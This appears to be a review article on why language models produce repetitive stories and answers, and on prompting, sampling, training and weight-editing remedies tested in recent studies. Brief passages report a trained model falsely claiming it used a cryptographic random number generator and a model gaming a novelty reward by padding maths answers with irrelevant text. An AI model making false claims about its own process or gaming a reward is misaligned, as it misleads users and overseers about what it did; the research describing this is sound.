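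The human rate is below 50%, so a human story was usually closer to a model's story than to another person's. This can happen if human stories are scattered around a centre and models' stories cluster near it, because a human story on one side is then closer to the centre than to a human story on the other side. A separate comparison, which used GPT-5 as the judge and counted only its most confident choices, is consistent with this explanation. The human rate was 6.8% against the four large models, 21.6% against the mid-sized ones and 50% against the small OLMo versions. The strongest models' stories therefore seem to be the most generic, meaning close to what anyone might write for that prompt.

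One weakness is that the method compares two stories by one model with two stories by different people. A person who wrote twice for the same prompt might also repeat themselves. But the models' stories also resembled those of other models. In the 28 test triplets that compared one model's story with another model's and a person's, human judges picked the other model's story as more similar 91% of the time.

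### Asking for a different story each time

The same researchers asked groups of models for stories as different as possible from all earlier ones. The models in each group took turns, so each received the others' stories as well as its own.

The models' stories still resembled one another more than human ones. Each model repeated itself less, but its stories were usually still closer to its own earlier ones than to those of other models. For this test, the researchers used a small judge model trained on GPT-5's choices, which agreed with people 77% of the time. Because the judge only picks the closer of two candidates, the result does not show how much overall variety grew.

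Such a request may work better for the short answers in NoveltyBench because a riddle or a car recommendation involves one main choice, while a story involves many. A model can change a story's hero and events and still end it with the same reconciliation.

### Raising the temperature

In Thennal D K and Hatzel's temperature test on the OLMo versions, top-p had no consistent effect. Temperature affected only the version without preference tuning, and even at 1.0 the judge rarely found that version's stories closer to a human story than to another model's. The highest temperature tested was 1.0, a common default, so the experiment provides little evidence about unusually high settings.

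In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain why higher temperature settings do not help much either. In the 14 models they studied, a few tokens usually hold most of the probability. The rest is spread over a very long tail that mixes good alternatives with tokens that make no sense. Each bad token is extremely unlikely, but there are so many that raising the temperature adds more probability to them in total than to the good alternatives.

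Suppose, for example, that the most likely token has a probability of 90%, nine good alternatives have 1% each, and 100,000 senseless tokens share the last 1%.

| Temperature | Favourite | Nine good alternatives together | Senseless tokens together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 1.2 | 73% | 15% | 12% |
| 1.5 | 27% | 12% | 61% |
| 2.0 | 3% | 3% | 94% |

Settings such as top-p exclude the least likely tokens, but this separates good tokens from bad ones only if every good token ranks above every bad one. To test this, Banayeeanzade and colleagues had models complete a text from many different next tokens, and a judge model decided which completions were acceptable. They found acceptable tokens far down the ranking, among unacceptable ones. A strict cutoff therefore removes good options, and the losses compound with each choice. If a cutoff keeps 80% of the good continuations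 at each of 20 choices, only about 1% of the good texts remain possible.

Tests of extreme settings support this account. *Gacha Decoding* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured variety with the Vendi score, roughly the number of clearly different answers in a set. Identical answers score 1, and ten answers with nothing in common score 10. The study counted only answers that were at least 95% as good as the model's average ordinary answer to the same prompt. For stories by GPT-OSS 120B, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 changed the score from 6.26 to 6.32 and lowered average quality from 12.8 to 11.5 out of 20. In another test, setting the temperature to 3 and sampling from the 20 most likely tokens reduced the score from 5.25 to 0.44, because hardly any stories were still good enough to count.

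Geng and colleagues report that users cannot change the temperature of Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 when the model reasons before answering.

### Asking for several answers with their probabilities

The best-known prompt-only remedy is Verbalized Sampling, from the paper by Zhang, Yu and colleagues that also derived how typicality bias sharpens a model's probabilities. For example, the user asks for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each, then picks one, instead of asking for a single joke. In the paper's example, five plain requests all produced the joke that the coffee filed a police report because it got mugged, while a single request for five jokes with probabilities produced five different ones.

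Zhang, Yu and colleagues argue that the method works because a sharpened model gives the most typical reply to any prompt. A request for one joke gets the most common joke, but a request for a set of jokes with probabilities gets a varied set, because texts that list examples rarely repeat one. They also argue that the stated probabilities approximate what the model learned in pretraining. When they asked Claude 4 Sonnet for US states with probabilities, the probabilities, averaged over ten replies, closely matched how often each state appears in a large collection of web text. A plain request returned mostly California and Texas.

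Drawing from a list would reduce duplicates even if the model always gave the same list. The five coffee jokes had stated probabilities of 18%, 15%, 12%, 10% and 7%. If every user received that list and drew one joke from it in those proportions, two users would get the same joke about 22% of the time, instead of every time. But no user would ever get a sixth joke, so the method still depends on the lists varying.

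Zhang, Yu and colleagues tested the method on models from 2025, with 30 answers to each prompt. The table gives the average distance between answers in embedding space, as a percentage:

| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| A list of five | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| A list of five with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |
| The same, with reasoning first | 25.8 | 38.2 | 62.9 |

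Much of the gain comes from asking for a list. For jokes, a plain list produced nearly nine tenths of the improvement that a list with probabilities did, and for stories it produced about six tenths. Adding probabilities made more difference in human ratings. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), raters scored pairs of stories 2.74 for single requests, 2.76 for plain lists and 3.06 for lists with probabilities.

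The outputs differ in content as well as wording. When one model was asked to continue "Without a goodbye," it wrote three stories in which a woman called Elara vanishes and leaves a cold bed. With Verbalized Sampling, the same model wrote about a friend's email, the last star going out, and a DJ who collapses in the middle of a song.

With this method, quality falls when a model has to write too many answers in one reply, and smaller models lost quality even with five. Larger models lost less, and gained 1.5 to 2 times as much variety as smaller ones. Users can also ask for answers with a probability below some threshold, such as 1%, and variety rose as the threshold fell. This is closer to a request for novelty than the basic method, because it asks for answers that are unlikely by the model's own estimate. However, the researchers measured only how much the answers differed from one another,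 not how far they were from familiar jokes or stories.

### Verbalized Sampling on newer models

The method still works on models from 2026, but a plain list sometimes does better. Geng and colleagues compared several methods on Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, with 256 answers to each prompt. Besides lists and Verbalized Sampling, they tried adding a random string of characters to the prompt, or a randomly chosen persona. The figures are Vendi scores for answers that passed the quality check:

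| Method | Opus 4.8, chat | Opus 4.8, stories | GPT-5.5, chat | GPT-5.5, stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 1.84 | 5.53 | 1.94 | 5.27 |
| Random string | 2.89 | 6.14 | 2.05 | 5.14 |
| Random persona | 5.54 | 8.37 | 3.22 | 6.73 |
| Plain list | 7.87 | 5.65 | 7.19 | 6.63 |
| Verbalized Sampling | 4.10 | 6.91 | 5.11 | 8.18 |
| Gacha Decoding | 13.12 | 11.84 | 9.87 | 11.10 |

For everyday questions, plain lists produced more variety than Verbalized Sampling. Geng and colleagues suggest this is because they tuned list length and collected many more answers than earlier studies. For stories, Verbalized Sampling did better than plain lists, because quality dropped sharply when a model had to write a long list of stories. When Opus 4.8 wrote stories in plain lists, 19% passed the quality check, compared with 47% for Verbalized Sampling and 80% for the plain prompt.

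A smaller test in *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) also found little benefit from asking for probabilities. On simple questions with many correct answers, GPT-4o covered 94% of the answers when asked to list them all and 92% with the Verbalized Sampling wording. A small Llama model covered 97% and 98%, respectively.

The claim that models can describe more variety than they produce has held up better. *CogGym* (2026) compared Gemini 3.1 Pro with people on a range of psychology experiments. The model's ordinary answers were far less varied than people's. But when asked to predict the distribution of human answers, the model came closer to the real distribution than ten of its own answers did in the vast majority of experiments.

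### Letting a program make the random choices

Gacha Decoding, the most effective method in the comparison, uses a program to make random choices for the model. The model first names a few decisions that shape the answer, such as a story's setting and narrator. It lists at least 32 options for the first decision, and the program picks one at random. The model then lists options for the next decision that fit that choice. After four decisions and a final choice among eight overall approaches, the model writes the story. Four choices among 32 options each allow about a million combinations.

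The random choice has to come from outside the model. When Geng and colleagues let Opus 4.8 pick "randomly" from its own lists, the Vendi score for everyday questions fell from 10.61 to 5.34, because the model tended to pick options from the middle of the list. Making each choice depend on the earlier ones also helps, since a story set in ancient Rome can involve gladiators, which might never appear in a general list of plots. When the program picked each feature independently, the score was 7.96.

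The method can produce answers that otherwise rarely appear. Asked for a horror story about a Singapore apartment, it produced several second-person stories, while none of the other methods produced one in 256 attempts. This is good evidence that the model could write such stories but rarely did.

The story results may overstate how well Gacha Decoding works, because the prompts listed the features on which a program later compared the stories, such as genre, tone and point of view. The other prompting methods received the same list, but Gacha Decoding is especially well suited to varying a list of features. It also needs about seven model calls per story, compared with one for a plain prompt. The method sometimes lowered quality too. Only 80% of Opus 4.8's everyday answers were valid with it, compared with 95% for the plain prompt.

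### Replacing favourite names

Character names are a simpler case because a program can count them. Mozo Quesada and colleagues measured repetition as the probability that two randomly chosen characters share a name. They split this probability into two parts to detect displacement, the shift of repetition from a banned favourite to the next one. The first part covers known favourites, names that made up at least 2% of the model's characters before any remedy, and the second covers all other names. A remedy that only moves the repetition lowers the first part and raises the second.

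The table compares three remedies, with results averaged over the models in the study. The last column shows how many names in the English stories appear in official US baby-name records.

| Remedy | Repetition of known favourites | Repetition of other names | Share of the most common name | Names in US records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.070 | 0.002 | 20.9% | 52% |
| Ban on the 20 favourites | 0.002 | 0.014 | 7.9% | 20% |
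| Reviewer model | 0.002 | 0.008 | 5.0% | 38% |
| Speculative naming | 0.000 | 0.004 | 2.6% | 44% |

The ban shifted some repetition to other names, where it rose about sevenfold. But Mozo Quesada and colleagues overstate this when they write that the new names concentrate just as heavily, because total repetition fell by roughly three quarters and the new favourites replaced less than a fifth of what the ban had removed. Their description does fit Llama 3.3 70B, which is excluded from the repetition averages because it rarely named its characters before the ban. After the ban, it named 78 characters Zorvath and 73 Zephyrine, and its repetition almost tripled.

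The ban also pushed models towards invented names. In the German stories, the share of names found in a birth register fell from 43% to 9%. The researchers count this as a loss of naturalness, but a user who asked for a name that nobody has might welcome it.

The reviewer is a second model that checks a database of used names and triggers a rewrite if a name has become too common. It reduced repetition more than the ban did, but the cost of a story varied widely with the number of rewrites.

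The remedy that worked best, speculative naming, combines Verbalized Sampling with a memory. The model writes a story with placeholders for the names and then proposes five sets of names with probabilities. A program keeps a record of how common each name is, both in the model's original stories and in the current run. In one version, the probability of choosing set i is

P(i) ∝ pᵢ × exp(−λ sᵢ),

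where pᵢ is the model's stated probability for the set, sᵢ is the sum of its names' recorded frequencies, and λ is the strength of the penalty. The version in the table is stricter. It takes the most probable set in which every name is still below 2%, and if there is none, the set with the lowest total frequency.

Most of the improvement came from the lists of names with probabilities. With no penalty (λ = 0), repetition fell by 89%, compared with 95% for the strict version. Placeholders alone, with the model filling in the names afterwards, reduced it by only about 60%. The memory matters over a long run. Without it, Elara remained the most common name through all 209 stories by Qwen 3.5 9B, at 9% to 12% of characters, whereas the name soon disappeared when the memory was used.

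Some displacement remained. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite began to produce Kaelen Voss, Kaelen Thorne and Kaelen Vane, which the program counted as different names. When the researchers counted only first names, repetition under the strict version was 0.010, barely below the reviewer's 0.011. By that count, the reduction would be closer to 85% than 95%.

Better names did not clearly make better stories. Three readers compared pairs of stories without knowing which method had produced each one. They preferred the names from speculative naming in six of the eight comparisons with a clear winner, but found the original stories more creative in seven of ten. Both results could be due to chance.

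### Giving the model specific material

Another approach is to give each request its own material. Wilkens (2026), in *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies*, had GPT-5 write opening chapters of novels. The basic prompt was only a request for the first chapter of a novel in a given genre. The complex prompt contained instructions to write a plan and character descriptions first and to be formally innovative and thematically original, along with a short biography of an imaginary author. GPT-5 had written the biographies by altering details of real authors' lives. One, based loosely on Ian McEwan, describes a writer born in Portsmouth in 1950 and raised abroad in a military family.

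The table gives the average embedding similarity between texts of the same kind:

| Genre | Basic prompt | Complex prompt | Published novels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary fiction | 0.682 | 0.580 | 0.635 |
| Science fiction | 0.665 | 0.601 | 0.653 |
| Mystery | 0.657 | 0.610 | 0.647 |

The complex prompt made the chapters clearly more varied. They even appear more varied than published novels, but that comparison is doubtful. Wilkens compared single chapters with whole books and represented each book by an average over its parts, which can hide differences between books.

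Wilkens did not test the parts of the complex prompt separately, so we cannot credit the biographies alone for the drop in average similarity from 0.682 to 0.580. But chapters that shared a biography had an average similarity of 0.71, slightly higher than under the basic prompt, even though their prompts also included the instructions to plan and be original. Those instructions evidently did not produce much variety while the biography stayed the same, so most of the drop probably came from changing the biography between requests.

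Information theory offers a way to describe this difference. The total variety of the answers, measured as entropy, has two parts:

H(answer) = H(answer | material) + I(answer; material).

The variety in a model's output has two parts. The first is the variety that remains when the material in the prompt stays the same. The second, called mutual information, comes from changing the material and cannot exceed the material's entropy. The word "original" is identical in every prompt, so it adds nothing to the second part. It can only help by making the model less predictable for a given prompt, which training has made difficult. Wilkens used 233 biographies for literary fiction, so even if GPT-5 always wrote the same chapter for the same biography, it could still produce 233 different chapters.

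Other experiments support this explanation. In the study of names, most prompts included five pictured items that the story had to use. Without the items, the average similarity between stories rose from 0.271 to 0.312, and the share of near-duplicates rose from 38% to 71%. Similarity was still 0.309 when the prompt left out the items but told the models to avoid clichéd names. In Geng and colleagues' comparison, a random persona added more variety to stories than a random string of characters, which gives the model nothing to write about.

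Specific details in a prompt do not always change the output. Wilkens told GPT-5 to write some chapters as if in a particular year between 2005 and 2016, and this made no measurable difference. The published novels hardly changed over those years either, so the date may have given the model little information about what to change. Details change the story only if they imply different content, and a user who keeps supplying the same biography will probably get similar chapters.

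### Novelty, diversity or new wording

Nearly all of these experiments measured diversity, so they provide little evidence that any remedy makes a single answer more novel. Lists, Verbalized Sampling, personas and external random choices spread a model's answers over more of the ideas it already has. Someone who takes one answer from a varied set may still get a familiar plot, though it is less likely to be the one everyone else got.

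The clearest gains in novelty come from prompts that state what to differ from, as *AlienBench* did with Earth animals. The ban on favourite names also increased novelty somewhat, since it led to more names that are on no official list. Asking for low-probability answers might work too, but no one has compared such answers with existing texts.

Some remedies mainly change the surface of the text. Replacing names leaves the rest of a story unchanged, and speculative naming with a moderate penalty lowered the average similarity between stories by only 0.013. Padmakumar and colleagues forbade models to reuse the main concepts of an earlier answer, but this made the wording of stories and poems only slightly more original. Raising the temperature did not reliably produce even this small gain in preference-tuned models, and high temperatures mostly added errors.

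Outputs can become more varied while also becoming more similar to existing work. Wilkens's complex prompt made the chapters less like one another but more like published novels. For mysteries, the average similarity to human-written books rose from 0.486 to 0.564. That suited Wilkens, who wanted to simulate real literature, but it would be a worse result for a writer who wanted something unlike existing mysteries.

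## Experiments that change the model's training or weights

Developers can train a model to give more varied answers, or directly edit its weights, the stored numbers that determine its output. Unlike prompts and sampling settings, these methods change the model itself. Several of them make answers much more varied with little loss of quality.

A change to a model's training or weights can make its answers more varied without making it respond better to requests for novelty. The model may vary its answers more whether or not anyone asks, or only when someone does. Telling which has happened requires testing the model with and without the request, both before and after the change, and few researchers have done this.

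### Rewarding answers that are good and rare

Preference tuning often uses the best and worst of several answers to a prompt, however common the best one already is. Three studies changed the training to favour good answers that are also rare. A small example shows how their methods differ. Suppose a model answers "Write a short joke about programming" four times, and the answers get these invented quality scores:

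| Joke | Quality | Share of the other jokes that differ from it |
|---|---|---|
| A: good joke about a "bug" | 0.9 | 2/3 |
| B: weak joke about a "bug" | 0.4 | 2/3 |
| C: good joke about coffee | 0.8 | 1 |
| D: weak joke about a keyboard | 0.3 | 1 |

Ordinary DPO would typically train the model to prefer A to D, which makes jokes about bugs more likely.

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, choose a different pair. Their method, DivPO, first forms a pool of good answers and a pool of poor ones. If each pool covers a fifth of the range between the lowest and highest scores, A and C go into the good pool, and B and D into the poor one. DivPO then pairs the rarest good answer with the most common poor one. If the model tells bug jokes more often than the others, it learns to prefer C to B. The researchers tried three measures of rarity: the model's own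 probability for the answer, how often its words appear in the other answers, and another model's assessment.

Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, keep the ordinary pairs but give some of them more weight:

loss for a pair = deviation of the preferred answer × ordinary DPO loss.

An answer's deviation is its average distance from the other answers to the same prompt. Chung and colleagues measure this distance with embeddings, then rescale the deviations so that the smallest is 0 and their sum is the number of answers. With the simple distances in the table, A and B would get a weight of 0, and C and D a weight of 2. The pair in which C beats D would count double, and the pair in which A beats D would not count.

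The least unusual answer to each prompt therefore gets no weight, however good it is. This is probably why quality dropped when Chung and colleagues used at most four answers per prompt. Setting a minimum weight of 0.1 brought quality back to the level of ordinary DPO but lost some of the added variety.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, apply a similar idea to reinforcement learning. In their method, DARLING, a classifier decides which answers are equivalent, and the reward is

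reward = quality × share of the other answers that differ.

With the combined reward, jokes A to D would earn 0.60, 0.27, 0.80 and 0.30. Training makes answers more likely if they score above the group's average, and less likely if they score below it. On quality alone, A would be 0.30 above the average and C would be 0.20 above. With the combined reward, A is only 0.11 above the average and C is 0.31 above. Because the method multiplies the two scores, a weak joke such as D cannot earn a high reward just by being unusual.

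### How much variety the methods added

Lanchantin and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to invent random people, each with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. The original model named more than 10% of them Astrid. The researchers measured variety by sampling 10,000 answers and dividing the number of different names, cities or occupations by the number of valid answers. The average was 24% for the original model. When the model kept generating new examples during training, the average fell to 9% with ordinary DPO and rose to 54% with DivPO, at about the same quality. Variety was therefore more than six times as high with DivPO as with DPO. The paper's abstract gives the increase as 45.6%, which is the difference in percentage points.

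In another task, the model listed five words that could appear in a story with a given title. For "The Eyes of the World", 16 lists from the DPO model contained 31 distinct words, and "witness" appeared 11 times. The DivPO model used 58 distinct words. Across all titles, one version of DivPO was 74.6% more diverse than DPO, with a 6.4% drop in quality. This gain in diversity applies only to the word lists, although the abstract calls it an increase in "story diversity". When the original Llama model turned the lists into full stories, those based on DivPO's lists had only 15% more distinct words than those based on DPO's. That figure may understate the difference in plot, since all stories share many ordinary words.

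Chung and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on stories from r/WritingPrompts, using readers' upvotes as a sign of quality. The ideas in the best model's stories were nearly as varied as those in human stories, and the stories' predicted upvotes were close to those for GPT-4o's. Five of the researchers compared sets of four story summaries without knowing which model each set came from. They judged the trained model's sets more varied than GPT-4o's in every comparison. They judged its sets more varied than those from a model trained with ordinary DPO in 62% of comparisons and less varied in 26%, and found no clear difference in quality.

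The human stories account for some of the variety, because ordinary DPO on the same data also produced more variety than GPT-4o. The trained model may also get some of its variety by ignoring the prompt. For the prompt "Why are you shaking, my love? You are king now," all four of GPT-4o's stories were about someone struggling with new responsibility. Of the trained model's four stories, one was about a couple sheltering from a storm and another was about a child who meets spirits while diving. The summaries of these two have no obvious connection to the prompt.

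Li and colleagues trained two Llama models on 10,000 WildChat prompts and tested them on NoveltyBench. They also had GPT-4o compare the models' answers to general requests with those of GPT-4 Turbo:

| Model and training | Distinct answers out of ten | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 5.28 | 31.9% |
| Reinforcement learning on quality alone | 2.08 | 48.7% |
| DARLING | 5.49 | 55.2% |
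| Llama 3.3 70B, original | 2.95 | 44.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on quality alone | 2.31 | 73.3% |
| DARLING | 4.26 | 80.4% |

DARLING mostly prevented a loss of variety in the smaller model but clearly added variety to the larger one. Rewarding variety produced only part of the difference, because Li and colleagues also removed a standard step that magnifies small differences between rewards. When they kept that step, the smaller model gave only 3.35 distinct answers.

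On a separate creative writing test, the smaller model did especially well at being "interesting and original" and avoiding clichés. This suggests that individual answers also became more novel, although another language model judged them.

In the published examples, the trained model varies its answers without being asked to. One user asked for a single website that sells leather wallets, without any reasoning. The original 70B model answered "Amazon" four times. After DARLING training, it answered Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again, but explained each choice at length despite the instruction. When asked to pick a number between 1 and 100, the original model chose 53 four times. The trained model chose 53, 73, 67 and 53, and three of these answers included the false claim that it had used a cryptographically strong random number generator.

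### Models that exploit the novelty score

A model can learn to raise its novelty score without producing new ideas. Li and colleagues showed this by replacing their classifier with a simpler measure, the share of four-token phrases that appear in no other answer. On maths problems, a small Qwen model learned to add irrelevant text, sometimes in another language. After one correct answer, it added a passage about which parts had been difficult and what it had learned. Its average accuracy was 22.5%, compared with 23.4% when the reward ignored variety and 26.9% with the classifier.

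On ordinary requests, rewarding new phrases produced answers about as good as DARLING's, but only 3.59 of every ten were distinct. This fits the earlier finding that new wording can hide a repeated idea.

The classifier is harder to exploit, but it isn't a fully independent check. It was trained on the same human labels as the classifier that NoveltyBench uses for scoring, and it agrees with people only 78% of the time. A model could therefore learn to exploit errors that the two classifiers share, and the benchmark would count the result as variety.

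Length can also distort the scores. *Diverse, not Short* (2025) corrects for this by balancing diversity, quality and length when selecting training examples. Training on only 3,000 pairs of answers made the output of Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 models more varied on four creative tasks, with little change in quality.

A model that scores well on diversity of wording and meaning may still tell stories with the same structure. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* (2026) found that the emotional arcs and openings of stories became less varied even when training used techniques meant to preserve diversity. The paper's tentative explanation is that the preference data contain hidden biases toward certain patterns, which training exploits and amplifies. Rewarding different words or plots would not correct a bias toward, say, stories that end in quiet hope.

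### Editing weights without further training

Models can repeat the same answers even when the prompt explicitly asks for originality. *CreativityNeuro* (Schapiro, Park and colleagues, 2026) gave six small open-weight models the Divergent Association Task, which asks for ten unrelated words, and told them to be "as original and unusual as possible" and to avoid common words. On average, each model's ten most frequent words still made up 25.5% of its output, or two to three words in every list of ten.

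The models' most common words also overlapped. Nineteen words were in the top 30 for at least three of the six models, and "galaxy", "quasar" and "xylophone" were in the top 30 in all three model families (Llama, Qwen and Phi). These words seem unusual, which fits the idea that requests for originality have their own typical answers.

Schapiro and colleagues tried to reduce this repetition by changing some of the models' weights directly. They wrote pairs of creative and non-creative prompts, such as "Surprise me" and "Be precise", and measured how important each weight was for each kind:

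importance = size of the weight × strength of the signal it receives, added up over all the prompts.

The method selects the weights that rank near the top for creative prompts but not for non-creative ones, and multiplies them by 1 + α. For example, an α of 0.1 increases each selected weight by 10%. The method needs no examples of creative answers and no further training.

The change reduced the share of the ten favourite words from 25.5% to about 15.3%. It also raised the models' scores on the task to the 94th percentile of human results on average, compared with the 88th when the researchers only added creative examples to the prompt. The true gain is probably somewhat smaller, because the researchers tried many settings on the same task and reported the best one for each model.

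Tests on other tasks provide better evidence, because the researchers reused the settings they had chosen on the word task. In total, 720 people rated ideas for game-show challenges and unusual uses for objects. The edited models' answers scored 0.40 standard deviations higher for originality on the challenges and 0.36 higher on the uses. Steering the models' internal activity instead of changing their weights worked about as well on the word task, but the gains did not reliably carry over to the other two tasks.

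The edited models' ideas were also less useful. One of the best-rated suggestions was to turn a book into a giant marimba by hollowing out its pages, which raters found surprising but not very practical. Repetition fell much less than on the word task. The average similarity between a model's own answers dropped by 2.4% for the uses and 5.5% for the challenges.

The edited models responded better to requests for creative answers, which all three tasks involved. But Schapiro and colleagues did not test whether answers to ordinary prompts also became more unusual. The edit applies to every prompt, and it lowered accuracy on a standard test of factual knowledge by about three percentage points. Excluding the weights that mattered most for that test from the edit did not prevent the loss.

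### Fine-tuning on good books

Training a model on better prose is another way to move it away from stock prose. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) compared short passages by 28 writers, nearly all from graduate writing programmes, with passages by three language models. Each passage had to be in the style of one of 50 acclaimed authors. When the models had only instructions and examples, expert judges preferred the human passages 82.7% of the time. After the models were fine-tuned on an author's complete works, the judges preferred the models' passages 62% of the time.

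A companion paper, *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), suggests that fine-tuning removed many signs of chatbot writing. An automatic detector recognised 97% of the passages written from a prompt alone as AI-written, but only 3% of those from the fine-tuned models. Before fine-tuning, cliché density partly explained why experts disliked the passages that the detector recognised, but it had no clear effect afterwards.

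Whether these passages are original depends on what they are compared with. They are clearly unlike ordinary chatbot output, but the task was to sound like a particular author, and the judges rated both how well each passage did so and its quality. Success therefore meant moving closer to existing work in style.

Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that the task also required originality, because the writers and models had to compose new prose and choose their own words, voice and framing. This is a reasonable defence against the charge of copying, but the prompts specified the content in detail. The results are therefore better evidence of skilled imitation than of new ideas, and they provide little evidence about whether a fine-tuned model can invent an unusual plot. The judges also did not compare several passages by the same model, so their judgements don't show how similar its passages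 were to each other.

*Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) proposes training a base model on creative writing with many styles and kinds of narrative, rather than on one author's books. To restore the ability to follow instructions, the method then adds the difference between the original post-trained model's weights and the base model's weights, multiplied by a number between 0 and 1. A lower number should keep more of what the model learned from the stories but make it somewhat worse at following instructions. After this step, the method trains the model with reinforcement learning.

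### Training a model to respond to the request

In an early study of forbidden topics, *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback*, Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) wanted a model to avoid any topic the instructions named, without separate training for each one. They had a language model write conversations in which a chatbot mentioned a forbidden topic, such as Nike, instead of an approved alternative, such as Adidas. The model then criticised the chatbot's last reply and rewrote it to remove the topic. The researchers used DPO to train other models to prefer the rewritten reply to the original.

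The researchers tested the trained models on pairs of topics that were not in the training data, in conversations that tended to lead to the forbidden topic. The table shows how often each model mentioned it:

| Model | Without the ban | With the ban |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes 7B | 33% | 36% |
| OpenHermes 7B after training | 34% | 17% |
| OpenHermes 13B | 34% | 34% |
| OpenHermes 13B after training | 34% | 15% |
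| GPT-4 | 33% | 13% |

The models learned to respond to the instruction rather than just to avoid certain topics, since the rates without the ban hardly changed. The skill also carried over to new topics. The newer models that Vasileva tested usually obey a simple ban, but it is unclear which kind of training helped.

The same training might not work for a request to be original. Castricato and colleagues named both the topic to avoid and the topic to discuss instead, so the model did not have to work out what was typical or think of an alternative. They left it to future work to study bans on several topics at once or on whole categories.

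A similar test for novelty would compare answers to "Write a story" and "Write an original story" before and after training. The main experiments on DivPO, DARLING and the weighted form of DPO did not include this comparison. They show that training can make a model more varied by default, which helps people who ask for something original but also affects people who want the usual answer.

*CreativeInstruct* (Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2026) comes closer to a model that can switch between the two. The researchers trained a model to insert markers into its own text. These markers steer the writing towards the freer style of a base model while keeping the quality of a post-trained one. People rated the results more creative than the ordinary post-trained model's in 70.3% of cases. The model learns when to insert the markers, so the experiment does not yet test whether it responds to a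 user's request for originality. In principle, a developer could turn the markers on only when someone makes such a request.
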